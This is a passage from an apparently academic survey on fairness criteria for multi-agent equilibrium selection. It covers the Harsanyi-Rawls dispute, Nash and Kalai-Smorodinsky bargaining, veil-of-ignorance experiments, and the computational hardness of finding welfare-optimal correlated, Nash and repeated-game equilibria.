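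The theorem also does not specify the weights. In the running example, BB has the larger weighted sum if player 2's weight is less than twice player 1's, and SS has the larger sum if it is more than twice. Harsanyi's other argument supports equal weights. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) counts a preference as moral if a person would hold it given an equal chance of being in anyone's place, with that person's tastes. Someone with an equal chance of being player 1 or player 2 expects 2.5 from BB, 2.25 from the coin and 2 from SS, so they choose BB. When the number of people is fixed, someone with an equal chance of being each of them chooses the outcome with the largest average payoff, which also has the largest sum.

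John Rawls objected that this treats a group like one person. Someone who gives up a pleasure today for a larger one tomorrow gets the larger one, but player 2 at BB gets 1 every time and never receives the average of 2.5. Rawls also complained that utilities measured from choices under risk reflect a taste for gambling, which he thought had no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that willingness to take bad odds shows how much a person wants the prize. If someone pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000, the $1,000 must matter to them at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Sen doubted this was enough. The theorem shows that an observer must add up numbers that represent people's choices between lotteries, but not that those numbers measure how well their lives go.

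### The best deal for the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their wealth, social position and talents from them. Harsanyi had used much the same device, but with equal odds of ending up in each place. Rawls gave his choosers no odds, and argued that they should then pick the arrangement whose worst place is best. In the running example, the lowest payoff is 1 at BB and 2 at SS, so they would choose SS.

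Rawls thought such caution reasonable only when people can't estimate the odds, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. He derived the difference principle, under which inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*).

A simpler argument for maximizing the minimum payoff doesn't need a veil of ignorance. An egalitarian can justify the choice to whoever ends up worst off by pointing out that under any other available choice, someone would have been at least as badly off. A utilitarian can tell player 2 at BB only that player 1 gained more than player 2 lost.

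Harsanyi objected that maximizing the minimum payoff sacrifices large gains for tiny ones. He described someone who must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The flight might crash, so a person who considered only the worst case would have to take the dull job, however small the risk. In one of his moral examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under the difference principle, the doctor would give it to the cancer patient, who would live a few months longer, and the other patient would die. In the running example, if player 1's payoff from BB were 1,000 instead of 4, the egalitarian criterion would still select SS, and player 1 would lose 998 so that player 2 could gain 1.

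One reply is that Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society, not a doctor's decisions about patients. This answers the medical example, but it also means that someone who applies the egalitarian criterion to a single deal between two agents can't simply cite Rawls to justify it.

Harsanyi also attacked the ban on probabilities. He argued that a person who refuses to assign any still has to act, and that choosing by the worst case amounts to treating it as certain or nearly so. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks this objection mistakes a moral dispute for a technical one about decision theory. On Moehler's account, Rawls left out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between separate people, while Harsanyi's equal odds express an ideal of impersonality, in which it makes no difference whose utility is whose. If Moehler is right, the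 veil can state either moral view clearly but can't be a neutral test between them, because each author's treatment of probabilities already assumes his conclusion.

### Terms that both sides can accept

The defence of the Nash criterion starts instead from what the parties could agree to without comparing their utilities. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that, when two bargainers have made rival offers, the one with proportionally less to lose by giving in should concede. Suppose player 1 proposes BB and player 2 proposes the fair coin, which yields (3, 1.5). By giving in, player 1 would lose a quarter of its 4 and player 2 a third of its 1.5, so player 1 should accept the coin. If player 2 proposes SS and player 1 proposes the coin, player 2 would lose a quarter by giving in and player 1 a third, so player 2 should accept the coin.

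Harsanyi showed in 1956 that this always leads to Nash's solution. Let player 1 offer (x₁, x₂) and player 2 offer (y₁, y₂), measured as gains over the disagreement point. Player 1 has proportionally less to lose when

(x₁ − y₁)/x₁ < (y₂ − x₂)/y₂,

which rearranges to x₁x₂ < y₁y₂. The player whose offer has the smaller product is therefore always the one who should concede. Each side measures its loss as a fraction of its own gain, so nobody has to decide whether a unit for player 1 is worth as much as a unit for player 2.

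The Nash criterion's weakness is its dependence on the disagreement point. Giving player 1 a payoff of one unit for a mismatch shifts the Nash choice towards BB, although the players would enjoy the concerts exactly as much as before. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite met this problem in 1955 in a case about two musicians in adjoining rooms. The trumpeter preferred both playing at once to silence, and the pianist preferred silence. Braithwaite's bargaining formula, which is related to Nash's, gave the trumpeter more evenings to play because a breakdown in bargaining would hurt him less. Rawls objected that giving to each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice.

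Defenders of the product can argue that a voluntary agreement has to leave each party better off than its fallback, and that a party with a good fallback will refuse terms that ignore it. This is a sound reason to expect terms that reflect fallbacks, but a weaker reason to call them fair. Defenders can also change the starting point, as Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura did in 1979 when they turned Nash's formula into a welfare function for a whole society. They measured gains from a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, so being able to hold out gives no one an advantage. But someone then has to choose that state, and the product still can't account for the disability in Sen's case.

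### Fairness as a way of selecting equilibria

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier kept the idea of a bargain but tried to remove unfair advantages from its starting point. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get, and its relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up. He argued that rational bargainers make the largest relative concession as small as possible. For two players this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so in the running example it selects the fair coin, where each player concedes a quarter. Gauthier added a proviso that a party's starting position may not include anything it holds only because it made the other side worse off. If player 1 earned its unit from a mismatch by taking it from player 2, the proviso would exclude that unit and the rule would again select the fair coin.

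Gauthier went further and argued that rational people would keep such bargains even when they would gain by breaking them, provided they could recognise others with the same disposition. The economist Ken Binmore disagreed, because he thought an agreement that isn't an equilibrium won't last. He gave fairness the more modest role of helping people choose among equilibria. In his view, people live in a repeated game with a vast number of equilibria, and norms of fairness evolved because groups needed a quick way to settle on one.

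Binmore used this to explain when Harsanyi is right and when Rawls is. Behind a veil that gives them equal odds of either role, both players would agree to BB. Once the veil lifts, whoever turns out to be player 2 has no reason to respect a coin toss that never took place, and can demand a new deal. If an outside power holds the players to the original deal, the utilitarian outcome stands. Without one, the only deal that neither player will want to reopen gives both roles equal gains, measured on a scale of comparison that their society has come to share. A designer who fixes an agent's policy before deployment can act as the outside power, at least until someone retrains the agent.

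Peter Vanderschraaf (2018) also treats solutions to bargaining problems as conventions, which can arise when people learn from experience or settle on an outcome that stands out. Such accounts fit learning agents well and explain why a group has the norm it has, but they don't show that the norm is just. A group can learn to favour player 1 every time by playing BB, which is as stable as any other equilibrium.

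### Agents that play both roles

Harsanyi asks people to imagine having an equal chance of being either player. Software can actually have that chance, since a trading program may buy as often as it sells. De Jonge and Zhang modelled bargaining over a finite list of offers as a "concession game" and proposed one of its Nash equilibria as the solution, but the game usually has several and they had no way to choose among them. In *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces*, De Jonge (2023) selects one by assuming that each agent plays either side equally often. An agent's average payoff at an equilibrium is then half the sum of the two players' payoffs, so both agents want the equilibrium with the largest sum.

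In the running example, this means choosing BB, where the average payoff is 2.5, over SS, where it is 2. Neither agent has to care about the other or take a moral point of view. The problem of comparing units also disappears if one principal collects the payoffs from both roles, because that principal compares only its own gains with its own losses.

The roles don't have to be balanced exactly. Suppose agent A is player 1 in a share q of encounters and agent B is player 1 in the rest. BB is then worth 1 + 3q to A and 4 − 3q to B, while SS is worth 2 to each. Both prefer BB as long as q lies between one third and two thirds. At q = 0.8, A expects 3.4 from BB but B expects only 1.6, so the bargaining problem returns. Many agents have roles this uneven. A tenant's agent, for example, rarely acts for landlords. The argument also can't choose between equilibria whose payoffs have the same sum,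 such as the two concerts in the symmetric game.

### Rewards, principals and outsiders

When roles are fixed, the sum and the minimum require a way to compare one party's payoffs with another's. Harsanyi thought such comparisons made sense between people because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. He argued that anyone with another person's biology and life history would have that person's utility function, so comparing two people means comparing two lives that the same person might have led. This argument doesn't apply to the rewards of two artificial agents. A designer chose each reward scale, often for reasons such as stable training, and could have multiplied every reward by ten without changing the agent's preferences, so the sum of two such rewards doesn't measure total welfare.

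A designer can respond by building a common scale, for example by rescaling each agent's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by “multimatum”*, construct another scale for two parties with a large range of possible policies, and derive an efficient compromise from it. They also give a procedure in which the two parties take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. This procedure reaches the compromise when both parties play strategically. Such a scale makes the criterion well defined and treats the parties' preferences evenly, but it doesn't necessarily treat their needs evenly.

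The Nash criterion does not require comparing reward scales, but it still depends on attitudes to risk, so a reward that misrepresents the principal's attitude can change the outcome. Every criterion therefore depends on how accurately the reward represents what the principal wants.

Two agents may also represent very different numbers of people, which can change the equilibrium a criterion selects. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are benefits per person, and that agent 1 serves one person while agent 2 serves three. The total benefit to the four people is 7 under BB and 8 under SS, so the utilitarian criterion switches to SS. The Nash criterion does too if each agent's payoff enters the product once for every person it serves. The egalitarian criterion already selected SS. With this weighting, all three criteria therefore select the same equilibrium, although their selections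 differed when each agent counted once.

People whom no agent represents can matter too. If BB made an outsider worse off by 2, the total would fall from 5 to 3, below the 4 at SS. Pricing agents for two sellers could divide the profits by any of these criteria, but at the customers' expense.

### What people choose

Philosophers have long disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and researchers have now tested the question with principles for AI. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in the United Kingdom. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in fields of unequal density, with an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, which the researchers presented as people in all but one study. The participant chose whether the assistant's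 principle would be to collect as many trees as possible, which helped those in the dense fields, or to collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others afterwards.

In the first study, the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by a factor of 9.3, but with only 239 participants the confidence interval was wide (2.7 to 37.6). Two larger studies, with about 890 participants each, give a better estimate. The factor was 2.6 when participants read about the harvest and 2.2 when they steered a figure through it in real time.

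The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. The informative responses came from participants who would now lose by repeating their first choice. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil repeated that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of those who had known their field repeated their choice.

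Participants' explanations of their choices are relevant to the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. If people behind the veil were only protecting themselves, their attitudes to risk should predict what they chose. In the first study, those attitudes accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices, while mentions of fairness in the explanations accounted for 51.2%. However, participants wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices made for other reasons.

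Two of the studies make the veil's effect harder to interpret. In one, participants knew that the rest of the group were bots, and the veil still raised the odds by a factor of 4.5. Either they wanted to be fair to programs or they were acting partly out of self-interest. In the other, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The veil then had no significant effect on choices, so much of its effect may have depended on the wording of the descriptions.

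Weidinger and colleagues offered no middle option, though earlier experiments suggest that many people want one. Norman Frohlich and colleagues found in the 1980s that participants often preferred to guarantee everyone a minimum and maximise the total above it. Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance can also favour the total. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found in 2019 that it made people more willing to sacrifice one life to save several. This is weaker evidence against Rawls than it looks, because someone dies whichever option is chosen, so the worst outcome is equally bad.

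In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) showed adults in the United States three proposals from a health department, each with different benefits for three groups of equal size, and asked which was the best compromise. When one proposal had the largest sum of the groups' benefits and another had the largest product, participants given only the numbers picked the one with the largest product in 116 of 216 responses and the one with the largest sum in 37. With charts to help them, participants picked the one with the largest product in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on the charts.

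These results are weaker evidence for multiplication than they seem. Every benefit in the main set of scenarios was 1, 51 or 101. With those values, and leaving ties aside, the sum and the product can disagree only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while another gives all three 51. The even proposal also has the higher minimum, so participants who simply liked equality would make the same choice as those who followed Nash. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged participants to choose the even proposal. However, Moore and colleagues found the same preference for the product over the sum when benefits were drawn at random from 1 to about 100, and in a separate comparison participants preferred proposals with the highest product to those with the highest minimum.

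The sum and the product rarely give different answers on existing collections of moral judgements. Moore and colleagues found that they differed in about 1.5% of nearly 99,000 cases from a database of everyday dilemmas, and in 0.7% of 12,600 cases about whom a self-driving car should spare.

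## Computing the selected equilibrium of a one-shot game

A criterion helps a designer only if someone can find the equilibrium it selects. In the running example this takes a few lines of arithmetic, but a game between two trading programs with 1,000 actions each has a million cells in its table, so it matters how fast the work grows with the size of the game. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

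For games played once, the difficulty depends much more on the kind of equilibrium than on the criterion. If the agents share a signal, they can use correlated equilibria, and all three criteria are tractable for any game whose payoff table can be written out in full. If the agents have to randomise independently, only Nash equilibria are possible, and all three criteria are almost certainly intractable in the worst case.

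### Correlated equilibria

In the earlier example of two drivers at a crossing, each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if they collide. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A mediator's lottery assigns probability a to both yielding, b to only player 1 going, c to only player 2 going, and d to both going. For both players to obey the mediator, four conditions must hold, one for each combination of player and instruction. The table weights each payoff by its probability.

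| Instruction | Obeying | Disobeying | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is told to go | 7b | 6b + 2d | b ≥ 2d |
| Player 1 is told to yield | 6a + 2c | 7a | 2c ≥ a |
| Player 2 is told to go | 7c | 6c + 2d | c ≥ 2d |
| Player 2 is told to yield | 6a + 2b | 7a | 2b ≥ a |

All four conditions are linear, as are the requirements that the four probabilities be non-negative and sum to 1. Together they define a polytope, a solid with flat faces, in which every point is a correlated equilibrium. The total payoff, 12a + 9b + 9c, is also linear. Maximising a linear function over a polytope is called linear programming, and it can be done in polynomial time.

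This one is small enough to solve by hand. Adding the two conditions on yielding gives a ≤ b + c, so a can't exceed 1/2. Collisions only lower the total, so d should be 0, which makes the total 9 + 3a. The total is largest at a = 1/2, which forces b and c to be 1/4 each. This is the mediator's lottery described earlier, with a total of 10.5, or 5.25 for each player.

The egalitarian criterion needs one more variable, r. The programme requires each player's expected payoff to be at least r and makes r as large as possible. If the criterion compares gains, the programme subtracts each player's disagreement payoff first, and everything stays linear. The Nash product isn't linear, but its logarithm,

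log(x₁ − d₁) + log(x₂ − d₂),

is concave, meaning that it curves like a dome and has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) explains that algorithms can therefore approximate the Nash solution as closely as desired, in time polynomial in the number of digits.

At the crossing, all three criteria select the same lottery because the game is symmetric. No correlated equilibrium has a total above 10.5, so the smaller payoff can't exceed 5.25 and the product of the payoffs can't exceed 5.25². The selected lottery stays the same if gains are measured from any disagreement point that gives both players the same payoff.

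Doubling player 1's payoffs doubles both sides of player 1's equilibrium conditions, so the set of equilibria stays the same, but the criteria now select different points in it. The disagreement point here is the collision, (0, 0).

| Criterion | Both yield | Only player 1 goes | Only player 2 goes | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14, 2 |
| Egalitarian | 2/11 | 1/11 | 8/11 | 6.36, 6.36 |
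| Nash | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 10.5, 5.25 |

The players fare very differently under the three criteria, yet a computer finds each answer about equally easily.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, write out the programmes for the sum and the minimum with any number of players. Each programme has one probability for each outcome, and one condition for each player and each pair of actions (the one it is told to play and the one it might play instead). With two players and 100 actions each, a programme has 10,000 probabilities and 19,800 conditions, which is routine for modern software. Coarse correlated equilibria need only 200 conditions, because a player who decides whether to deviate before hearing its instruction can only switch to one fixed action.

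Requiring obedience also guarantees each player at least its security value in every correlated equilibrium, because any player can ignore the signal and play its safest strategy. A designer who uses security values as the disagreement point therefore needs no extra condition to keep the players at or above it. However, requiring obedience can rule out outcomes that everyone would prefer. Both drivers would prefer 6 each to 5.25 each, but if the mediator always told both to yield, either would gain by going.

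### Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players randomise independently. At the crossing, independence adds one equation,

ad = bc,

which isn't linear. Only three points of the polytope satisfy it. In two of them one driver always goes, and in the third each driver yields two thirds of the time. The traffic light, which picks one driver at random to go, lies halfway between the first two, but it has ad = 0 and bc = 1/4. Because the Nash equilibria are scattered points, an algorithm can't simply move from one to a better one. It can guess which actions each player uses and check the guess, but two players with 30 actions each have more than 10¹⁸ such combinations.

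Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that a shortcut is unlikely. They asked whether a game has an equilibrium that gives every player a payoff of at least r, which is a yes-or-no version of the egalitarian criterion. This question can be answered in polynomial time for correlated equilibria but is NP-hard for Nash equilibria, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). Of the six questions Gilboa and Zemel studied, all are hard for Nash equilibria, while only one, which asks for an equilibrium that uses few actions, is hard for correlated equilibria.

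In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) gave a single construction that covers both the total and the minimum, even in symmetric two-player games. It turns satisfiability, an NP-hard logic puzzle, into a game. Given a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds.

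In the game, each player can name a literal (a statement such as "x is true"), name a variable, name a clause, or opt out. With three variables, the payoffs are as follows.

- Two players who name literals get 1 each, or −2 each if the literals contradict each other.
- A player who names a variable while the other names a literal gets −1 if the literal is about that variable and 2 if it isn't.
- A player who names a clause while the other names a literal gets −1 if the literal appears in that clause and 2 if it doesn't.
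- A player who opts out gets 1 if the other doesn't, and both get 0 if both do.
- Every other payoff is −2.

Suppose the puzzle has a solution, and each player names its three true literals with probability 1/3 each. Both players get 1. A player who names a variable instead gets −1 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, which also averages 1. Naming a clause averages at most 1, because the solution makes at least one literal in every clause true. Opting out also gives 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If the players used an assignment that violated a clause, either could always get 2 by naming that clause, so this would not be an equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the only other equilibrium is the one in which both players opt out and get 0.

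An algorithm that could determine whether this game has an equilibrium better than (0, 0) could therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution. The choice of criterion makes no difference, because the better equilibrium has a total of 2, a minimum of 1 and a product, measured from zero, of 1, while all three are 0 at (0, 0). Settling for a fraction of the best total doesn't make the problem easier, because any equilibrium with a positive total reveals a solution.

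Suppose the same game has a mediator and every clause mentions three different variables, which leaves the puzzle NP-hard. The mediator draws a variable for each player independently and tells the player to name it as true or as false, at random. If it draws the same variable for both, it gives them the same literal, so they never contradict each other. Whatever literal a player receives, the other's literal is about any given variable one time in three and appears in any given clause at least that often, so no deviation gives a player more than 1. Both players get 1 whether or not the puzzle has a solution. This correlated equilibrium is easier to find because the mediator's lottery doesn't have to correspond to a single consistent assignment.

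NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many games are easier. An algorithm can find every equilibrium in which no player randomises by checking the cells of the payoff table one at a time, and can then apply any selection criterion to the list. Algorithms that search for randomised equilibria are often fast in practice, though they take exponential time on some games. The task is also easy for two players who play the game repeatedly, because threats can then make many more outcomes equilibria.

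Accepting approximate equilibria makes the problem easier, but it is still too slow to solve for large games. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each player's payoff may be up to ε below what its best response would earn. An algorithm from 2003 searches all strategies that use only a few actions, and takes time of roughly n raised to the power log n for n actions. With 1,000 actions and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰ steps. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, show that for any ε below 1/8, no algorithm is much faster at finding an approximate equilibrium that gives both players at least a given payoff. Their proof assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, which is that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes exponential time.

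Finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in the worst case under standard assumptions even without a criterion, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recounts. The criterion adds further difficulty, since Deligkas and colleagues' bound covers values of ε far larger than those for which finding any approximate equilibrium is known to be hard.

### Many players

Linear programming is fast relative to the size of the table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. A game with fifty players and two actions each has about 10¹⁵ possible outcomes. Large games are manageable only if they have a compact description. In a congestion game, for example, drivers choose routes and each road's delay depends only on how many drivers use it. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on its neighbours in a network.

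Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, found a polynomial-time algorithm that computes some correlated equilibrium for these and several other compact classes of games. Finding the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff is NP-hard in most of these classes. The exceptions include anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are, and graphical games whose networks are close to trees.

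Jiang and Leyton-Brown explain when the best correlated equilibrium is feasible to compute. Their method drops the obedience conditions and gives each one a weight instead. It lowers an outcome's total if a player would gain by disobeying, and raises it if the player would lose. At the crossing, the right weight is 3/4 for each condition on yielding and 0 for the others. When both drivers yield, each would gain 1 by going, so the total falls from 12 to 10.5. When only one yields, that driver would lose 2 by going, so the total rises from 9 to 10.5. A collision still scores 0. In a correlated equilibrium these adjustments can't be negative on average, so no correlated equilibrium can have a total above 10.5.

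The problem thus reduces to finding the outcome with the highest adjusted total for each set of prices the algorithm tries. This is tractable, for example, if the players form a tree and each plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour. For the egalitarian criterion, the algorithm also searches for a weight for each player, and the difficulty is the same in all the classes considered.

Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, prove that in compact games it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is any better than the lowest possible. They start from a game in which it is hard to tell whether any outcome reaches a certain total. They then share each outcome's total equally among the players and give every player an extra action. For example, with ten players and a target of 8, a player who alone uses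 the extra action gets 0.8 and the rest get nothing. If several players use it, they get 0.1 each and the rest get nothing.

The worst equilibrium is for everyone to use the extra action, which gives a total of 1. No outcome that involves the extra action has a higher total, so any better equilibrium must sometimes use the original outcomes. Switching to the extra action never lowers a player's payoff when someone is already using it, and it gives the player 0.8 when nobody is. The players will therefore obey only if they each average at least 0.8 from the original outcomes used, which requires an outcome with a total of at least 8. Finding any better equilibrium is thus as hard as finding such an outcome.

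The same problem arises under the other criteria. If no equilibrium has a total above 1, none can give all ten players more than 0.1, and none can have a product of payoffs above 0.1^10. Barman and Ligett extend their result to the egalitarian criterion and to approximate equilibria. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for aggregative games, a large class in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output of competing firms. The algorithm finds an approximate correlated equilibrium whose total is close to the best.

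In some games even finding one correlated equilibrium is hard. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves this for multilinear games, in which players choose from continuous sets instead of lists of actions. The proof covers equilibria computed to very high precision, but its extension to moderate precision relies on an unproved conjecture.

### Mixtures that learners can reach

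Some agents learn by repeated play instead of solving a linear programme. Low regret leads them towards the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but doesn't determine which equilibrium they approach. In *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) asked how many rounds two such agents need to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium with a nearly optimal total payoff.

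In each round the agents randomise independently, so T rounds of play produce a mixture of T independent pairs of strategies. The paper's term for such a mixture is T-sparse. With T = 1 it is a Nash equilibrium, and finding the best one is NP-hard. With n actions each, a mixture of n pairs can reproduce any lottery over the table, because each pair can fix one of player 1's actions and let player 2 randomise as the lottery requires. If T is n or more, linear programming therefore finds the best mixture in polynomial time. At the crossing, for example, the best lottery is a mixture of two pairs. With probability 3/4, player 1 yields and player 2 yields two thirds of the time. With probability 1/4, player 1 goes and player 2 yields.

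Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-hard as T grows from 1 to n raised to any fixed power below 1. Their proof builds on Gilboa and Zemel's, which uses cliques (groups of points in a network that are all connected to each other). Each player names a point, and they share a payoff if their points are connected, with a tiny bonus if they name the same one. Extra actions let a player punish a partner who names any one point too often, so the players have to spread their choices over a large clique.

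More rounds let the players collect the bonus more often. Suppose the clique has 12 points. In a single round, players who spread their choices evenly over it match one time in twelve. With three rounds, they can split it into three groups of four and use one group per round, so they match one time in four while still naming each point equally often overall. To come close to the best total, an algorithm has to find mixtures that reveal a clique at least a third the size of the largest one, or 1/T the size with T rounds. Even very rough approximations to the largest clique are NP-hard to find, so these mixtures are too.

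The result also holds for the egalitarian criterion if every round has equal weight. With equal weights, even guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best total is NP-hard.

The theorem applies to any efficient procedure, even one that knows every payoff and controls both agents, so it also limits every efficient learning rule. A standard rule called multiplicative weights quickly comes within ε of some coarse correlated equilibrium, in a number of rounds proportional to log n / ε², but reaching a good one is hard. Agents may still do well in a particular game if they start near a good equilibrium or the payoffs have a helpful structure.

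The limit on rounds also matters less for small games. Two agents with ten actions each normally train for far more than ten rounds, so the theorem does not constrain them. A designer who knows the payoffs can also compute the best lottery once and give the agents a shared signal. In a game with long sequences of moves, n is the number of complete plans of action. There are usually far too many plans to list, so linear programming over the full table is infeasible too. Anagnostides and colleagues note that maximising the total payoff is typically NP-hard for two-player games described as trees of moves, however many rounds the agents play.

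### Automated bidding

The same barrier appears in a market where programs already play against each other. Advertisers now often give a bidding program a goal instead of setting each bid themselves. A typical program buys as much value as it can without spending more in total than its purchases are worth. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

These rules can lead to waste. Suppose program A values one advertising slot at $100 and another at $1, while program B values only the other slot, at $100. Giving each program the slot it values more would create $200 of value. But nobody competes with A for its favourite slot, so A gets it for nothing and can afford to overpay for the other. If B bids $100 for that slot and A bids $150, A wins both slots for $100 and stays within its limit, because they are worth $101 to it. B can't outbid A without paying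 more than the slot is worth to B. The total value is $101, just over half of what was possible.

Researchers proved in 2019 that every equilibrium of these autobidding auctions achieves at least half the best possible total welfare. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, prove that for any fixed ε above 0, it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose welfare is within a factor of 2 − ε of the best equilibrium's. No efficient algorithm for choosing among equilibria can therefore improve on the 2019 guarantee unless P = NP. The proof uses auctions in which finding some equilibrium is trivial, so all of the difficulty comes from selecting a good one.

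If the auctioneer has estimates that are always at least a fraction γ of the bidders' true values and uses them as minimum prices, the limit falls from a factor of 2 to 2/(1 + γ), or about 1.33 when γ is one half. The paper also covers programs that are still learning and may never settle into an equilibrium. If they raise their bids whenever they have had money to spare for long enough, it is NP-hard to find a course of play within a factor of about 1.23 of the best total. This limit is weaker than the factor of 2 but applies to a much wider range of behaviour.

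In some large markets, the choice of equilibrium hardly affects total welfare because every equilibrium is nearly as good as the best outcome. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, study games where a condition called smoothness guarantees this as the number of players grows. Under further conditions, they show that certain no-regret learners efficiently reach a state where almost every player is close to its best response. But the guarantee covers only total welfare, so an equilibrium among 1,000 players can come within one percent of the best total and still leave several players with nothing. A designer who cares about the worst-off player therefore still has to choose among equilibria.

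## Fair equilibria of repeated games, held in place by threats

In a game played once, finding the best Nash equilibrium is intractable in the worst case, whichever criterion defines "best". This changes for two players when the game is repeated. Each agent can punish the other in later rounds, and the threat of punishment can stabilise outcomes that would be unstable in a single round.

### The folk theorem

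The central result is the folk theorem. Suppose two players repeat a game forever and each cares about its average payoff per round. Then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives them a particular pair of average payoffs if they can reach that pair by mixing the game's outcomes and it gives each player at least its security value.

*Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013) sketches the proof. The players follow a schedule of moves that produces the right average payoffs. If one player deviates, the other switches permanently to the strategy that limits the deviator to its security value. A gain in one round doesn't change an infinite average, and the deviator averages no more than its security value from then on, so it gains nothing by deviating.

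In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The security value is 1, so permanent cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game. A schedule in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects every second round is also an equilibrium, although player 1 averages 4 and player 2 only 1.5. Player 2 keeps cooperating because refusing would lead to permanent defection and an average of 1. Garrido-Merchán notes that even payoffs of 4.3 and 1.01 can be sustained, so we can infer almost nothing about how two agents behaved from a report that they reached an equilibrium of this game.

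The theorem assumes very patient players. If players discount later rewards, the threat of permanent defection can sustain mutual cooperation when the discount factor is at least 1/2. The lopsided schedule needs a factor of at least about 0.84, because player 2 has less to lose.

In the running example, the players need no threats to keep them to the schedule, because BB and SS are each stable in a single round. They can reach the egalitarian split, measured from the security values, by playing BB in two rounds out of nine.

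Repeating a game creates more equilibria but also makes them easier to search. The Nash equilibria of a one-shot game are typically scattered points, while the equilibrium payoffs of a two-player repeated game fill a polygon, made up of all the reachable payoffs that give each player at least its security value. It is easy to find the point in a polygon with the largest sum, minimum or product of payoffs. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, used this idea to find equilibria in polynomial time. The most demanding step is computing the two punishments, which takes two linear programmes. The resulting strategies are small machines that store only their place in the schedule and whether anyone has deviated.

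### How FolkEgal finds the egalitarian equilibrium

Littman and Stone's method starts from a complete payoff table, which isn't available when each round is a Markov game with far too many plans to list. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) solves this problem with the FolkEgal algorithm. Two agents repeatedly play the same Markov game from the same starting state, and each tries to maximise its average payoff per round. FolkEgal finds the egalitarian equilibrium to any desired precision, measuring each agent's gain from its security value.

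The method begins with two zero-sum games. In the first, agent 2 tries only to minimize agent 1's payoff. Solving this game gives agent 1's security value and the strategy agent 2 can use as a threat. The second game reverses the roles.

FolkEgal then treats the two agents as a single decision maker that controls every move and maximises

w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the agents' gains over their security values and w is a weight between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary planning problem for one agent, which standard methods solve without listing the plans. Setting w to 1 gives agent 1's favourite joint plan, and setting it to 0 gives agent 2's. If agent 1 gains less than agent 2 even under agent 1's favourite plan, nothing can raise the smaller gain further, and that plan is the answer. The same holds with the roles reversed.

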